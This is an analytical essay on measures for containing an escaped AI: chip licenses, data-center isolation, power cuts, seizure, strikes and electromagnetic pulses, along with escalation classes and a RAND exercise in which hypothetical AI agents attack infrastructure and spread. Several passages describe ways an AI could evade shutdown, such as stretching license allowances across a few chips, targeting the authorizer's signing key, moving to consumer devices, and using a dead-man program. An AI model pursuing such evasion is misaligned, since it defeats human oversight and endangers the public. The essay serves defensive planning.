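A remote off-switch has to receive its order. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, notes that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place. Petrie's design therefore makes the chip stop unless it keeps getting permission to run:

1. A small circuit in the chip, called a security block, generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes it to an authorizer, such as a regulator.
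2. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

Each chip would contain thousands of these blocks, and each block would control a small but essential job, such as routing data. To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without breaking the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would occupy about 0.5 percent of a chip like the H100.

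The allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so engineers restoring electricity after a power cut could not restart the AI by accident. Network isolation would also stop the chip once its allowance ran out, because licenses normally arrive over the network. Petrie treats this as a danger to legitimate users, and suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried drives as a fallback. Waiting days for a license to run out is far too slow to replace having a person cut the power at the breaker.

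An AI might also make the allowance last longer by running only a few chips at a time, because the allowance limits operations rather than time. If each of 100,000 isolated chips had one day of full-speed work left, an AI using sixteen at a time could in principle keep running for about 17 years. A license that expires after a fixed time would avoid this.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a pause button for chips already installed, and warns that licenses could be forged. Petrie adds that anyone who steals the authorizer's signing key can issue unlimited licenses, and proposes requiring several independent parties to use the key together. An AI running on the chips has no tools for editing their circuits, so the authorizer's office is probably an easier target for it than the hardware.

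None of this is ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of licenses enforced by firmware (the low-level code in a device) on existing chips as "medium" and estimates that they would take one to three years to develop. "Medium" means that the project needs some innovation, but that fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. These estimates are low-confidence and assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. Even if the licensing were developed, a government that had the chips could very probably break it.

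There has been little visible progress since. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 mechanisms and still places enforcement built into hardware among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in enforcement would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. If chip companies had started when the review appeared in April 2026, the chips would be common between late 2031 and 2034. H100s already have counters that track their operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software with access to the firmware can reach them.

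### Seizing a site

Police or soldiers who take over a data center can cut its cables and power even if the operator refuses to help. They can also erase every copy of the weights stored there. They need engineers, and usually a court order, so seizure may take days.

Whoever seizes the site also holds the weights of a frontier model, which a dishonest officer could carry out on a drive, so responders should search their own people too. Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves the data center, arranged in advance, would help prevent theft, and guards already at the gate wouldn't have to fight their way in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates such monitoring as highly feasible within two years.

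### Striking a site

A government has little reason to bomb a data center that its own police can enter, so strikes matter mainly for data centers in other countries. The best-known argument about such strikes concerns deterrence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that one country's race to superintelligence endangers every other country, because the leading country might lose control of its AI or might keep control and dominate everyone else. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, and sabotage is relatively easy. They could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and go as far as physical attacks on data centers. A government that expects this response should not make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured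 destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend clear warnings about how each side would escalate, AI sites far from cities, and more openness about what data centers are doing.

A leading objection to disabling or destroying hardware is that the attacker has to know what to hit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that governments track chips instead of hoping to detect secret data centers. Satellites can show a data center being built but probably not whether it is for AI. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce that much electricity, so a government might power a hidden site without using the grid. It could also train one model across many smaller sites.

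The threat of strikes gives governments a reason to hide and scatter their data centers, which would also make network isolation harder. The deterrence argument has some force now because today's largest clusters are easy to find, but it could weaken as countries respond to the threat. More openness would help, but it would require a country that fears being bombed to give its rivals better targeting information.

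Deterrence can influence a government's decision about what to build, but it does nothing about an AI that has already escaped. Bombing the AI's data center would stop the computing there and perhaps destroy the disks, but any copies elsewhere would keep running, and investigators would lose most of the evidence about where those copies were. Vermeer left strikes out of the RAND study of global options because they seemed hard to scale up against an AI spread around the world.

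### Electromagnetic pulse

Vermeer examined a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy that a nuclear explosion in space sends toward the ground. Its fastest component creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. This component peaks at 50,000 volts per meter, which puts 500 volts across a one-centimeter antenna, enough to permanently damage many small components.

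Buildings weaken the pulse, and one with metal siding and no windows would reduce the field about tenfold. The same antenna inside it would pick up about 50 volts. Many data centers are built roughly like this, so the machines responders most want to destroy are among the better protected.

The pulse from a single explosion can reach more than a million square kilometers, but it exceeds 75 percent of peak strength over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would need time to recover between detonations, and nobody knows how much.

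For the pulse to be a sensible choice, Vermeer argues, four things would have to be true:

- It damages enough of the electronics the AI depends on, which nobody can establish without setting one off.
- The country has enough suitable warheads and ways to deliver them.
- It hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to survive and fight back.
- Other nuclear powers don't mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

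Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four hold, especially if the pulse has to work worldwide. If responders know which sites to target, they would do better to cut power to a data center cluster or a region.

Long wires pick up more of an electromagnetic pulse than short ones, so the electricity grid is probably more vulnerable than a server in a metal building. The attack could therefore cause a very expensive blackout that eventually shuts down hospitals while data centers with generators keep running.

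### The measures side by side

People who want to stop an AI may want to stop it from acting on the outside world, copying itself, computing or existing at all. The table covers only the copies that each measure reaches.

| Measure | What it stops | Speed | Who can do it | Harm to others | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Outside action and copying to other sites | Minutes for the operator, hours or days for outsiders | Operator, landlord, or all the carriers together | Users lose the site's services | Easy |
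| Complete power cut | Outside action, copying and computing | Minutes for the operator, days if backup fuel has to run out | Operator or landlord; a utility only where there is no backup | Lost services, some damaged data | Fairly easy, in stages |
| Unplugging chosen servers | Outside action, copying and computing on those servers | Minutes for a rack, hours for a large hall | Staff on site | Usually small | Easy |
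| Expiring chip licenses (not yet available) | Outside action, copying and computing on licensed chips | Probably days | Licensing authority | Everyone whose license lapses loses computing | Easy, with a new license |
| Seizure | All four, if the people who enter erase the storage | Hours to days | Police or soldiers with engineers | Lost services, risk of stolen weights | Easy until they erase something |
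| Strike | All four, if it destroys the storage | Hours to days, with preparation | Armed forces | Deaths, lost data, possibly war | None |
| High-altitude pulse | Uncertain, because shielded machines may survive | Unknown, because of the pauses between detonations | A government with nuclear weapons | Blackouts over a huge area, possibly nuclear war | None |

If the authorities can enter a data center, seizing it can achieve everything a strike can, with far less harm. A strike therefore makes sense only if they can't enter and waiting would be worse than the likely retaliation.

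In the concentrated case, disconnecting the site from the network and then cutting its power is enough if the operator cooperates. If the operator refuses, the authorities should seize the site.

**In the spread case**, more destructive measures don't help responders find copies. Chip licenses are a partial exception because they could stop a copy on stolen or hidden chips without anyone finding it, once the chips' license ran out. But many copies would be in rented accounts, on chips whose real owner renews the license in good faith. The authority could stop those only by refusing renewals to everyone or by requiring each owner to account for its workloads before renewal. AI chips now in use don't have Petrie's blocks and would keep running.

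**In a mixed case**, the AI might have a cluster of 100,000 chips and fifty copies elsewhere, each on sixteen chips. The outside copies use 800 chips in total, so shutting down the cluster removes more than 99 percent of the AI's computing power. Responders should do that first, without waiting to find the fifty copies. If copies double every hour, which is the slower end of what Air and colleagues measured, waiting one hour would leave a hundred to find. A short delay might still be worthwhile if responders were minutes away from cutting off all the known copies together, since cutting off one site warns the copies at the others.

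### Isolate first, then power down

If staff are in the building, their best default is to cut the outside network links, stop any training, copy the memory of the suspect machines, and then switch off the AI chips. They should cut the links before the power because a site on backup power could still send data out. Either step would warn the AI, but cutting the links first leaves it no network route out.

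How long to wait before switching off depends on what the extra time is worth. Leaving the machines on for another hour makes sense only if

*V* > *p* × *H*

where *V* is the value of the evidence that investigators can save in that hour, *p* is the chance that the AI escapes or does serious harm during it, and *H* is the cost of that harm. If *p* is one in 10,000 and *H* is $10 billion, the hour costs $1 million. The first few hours may well be worth it, but *V* falls as investigators copy the most useful records, and *p* probably rises.

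Responders should cut the network and the power at the same time if the AI has taken over administrator accounts, if staff can't stop a training run by hand, or if nobody trusts the list of outside links. Cutting the power erases what was in memory, but waiting could do much more harm.

Cutting the network connection first is sometimes a mistake. If nobody is in the building, doing so may remove the engineers' only way to stop the computation. If the AI could harm people inside through the cooling, door locks or robots, staff should first disconnect those systems or cut the power.

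Which measure to use first also depends on who is available to act. At a site whose AI chips have no backup power, a utility can shut them down by opening one breaker, while the authorities might need days to get ten carriers to disconnect the site. If the operator won't cooperate, cutting the power should come first there.

A harder case is a program elsewhere that will do damage if it loses contact with the AI. Cutting the network and switching off the power would both trigger it, so changing their order doesn't help. Responders would have to find and disable the program first, or decide that the AI is already doing more damage than the program would.

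### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher sorts measures into three classes, ranging from those inside one facility (Class 0) to a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure (Class 2). Unplugging servers belongs in Class 0, and Gruetzemacher mentions an electromagnetic pulse as one possible way to cause a Class 2 shutdown.

Each escalation against a hostile AI would need approval from more senior people. Class 2 would need extremely strong evidence, which Gruetzemacher concedes officials may not get quickly.

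It is sensible for officials to move slowly from one class to the next, because each step affects many more people, but much less so within Class 0, which includes both isolating one building and cutting its power. If the alarm is credible, they should go almost straight to isolation, because an AI that is about to copy itself out benefits from every hour they spend on closer monitoring.

The classes are less useful for strikes. Destroying one data center with a missile disrupts a single facility, which sounds like Class 0, but it could start a war if the data center is in another country. Officials therefore need to consider how other governments would react, as well as how much infrastructure a measure disrupts.

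Class 1 also assumes that the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach. Gruetzemacher says the authorities must check this assumption when the AI is hostile, because it may have moved to ordinary consumer devices. In that case, shutting down three cloud regions would harm millions of customers and might barely affect the AI.

### What officials chose in RAND's exercise

RAND has tested how people might choose among such measures under pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise that began in spring 2025. The players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts.

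In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through systems worldwide, and were taking over factories.

The players wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had attacked, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if an AI had. They couldn't easily do both, so they looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These were to isolate data centers that might be compromised, strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, and plan how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

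Isolation has the advantage that officials can order it before they know who is behind an attack. But a "no-regret" measure can still do harm, because isolating the wrong data center cuts off its customers, and the players had no reliable way to tell which sites were compromised.

By the second half of the exercise, the agents had spread around the world, so isolating a few data centers could no longer contain them. Players in all four runs wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. An exercise like this is good evidence of what officials would try, but very weak evidence of whether those measures would work.

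Smith and colleagues also recorded that the players wanted but lacked a quick way to attribute the attack, experts who could analyze the AI, backups for critical infrastructure, and a channel to China set up in advance. Players in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications, so even a good order might not reach the people who had to carry it out.

The players had no detailed plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down, and no list of what to unplug first. In every run, they wanted to switch off particular systems rather than everything, but they thought the government's ability to do this was poor. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, since a software shutdown command might not work on a compromised system.
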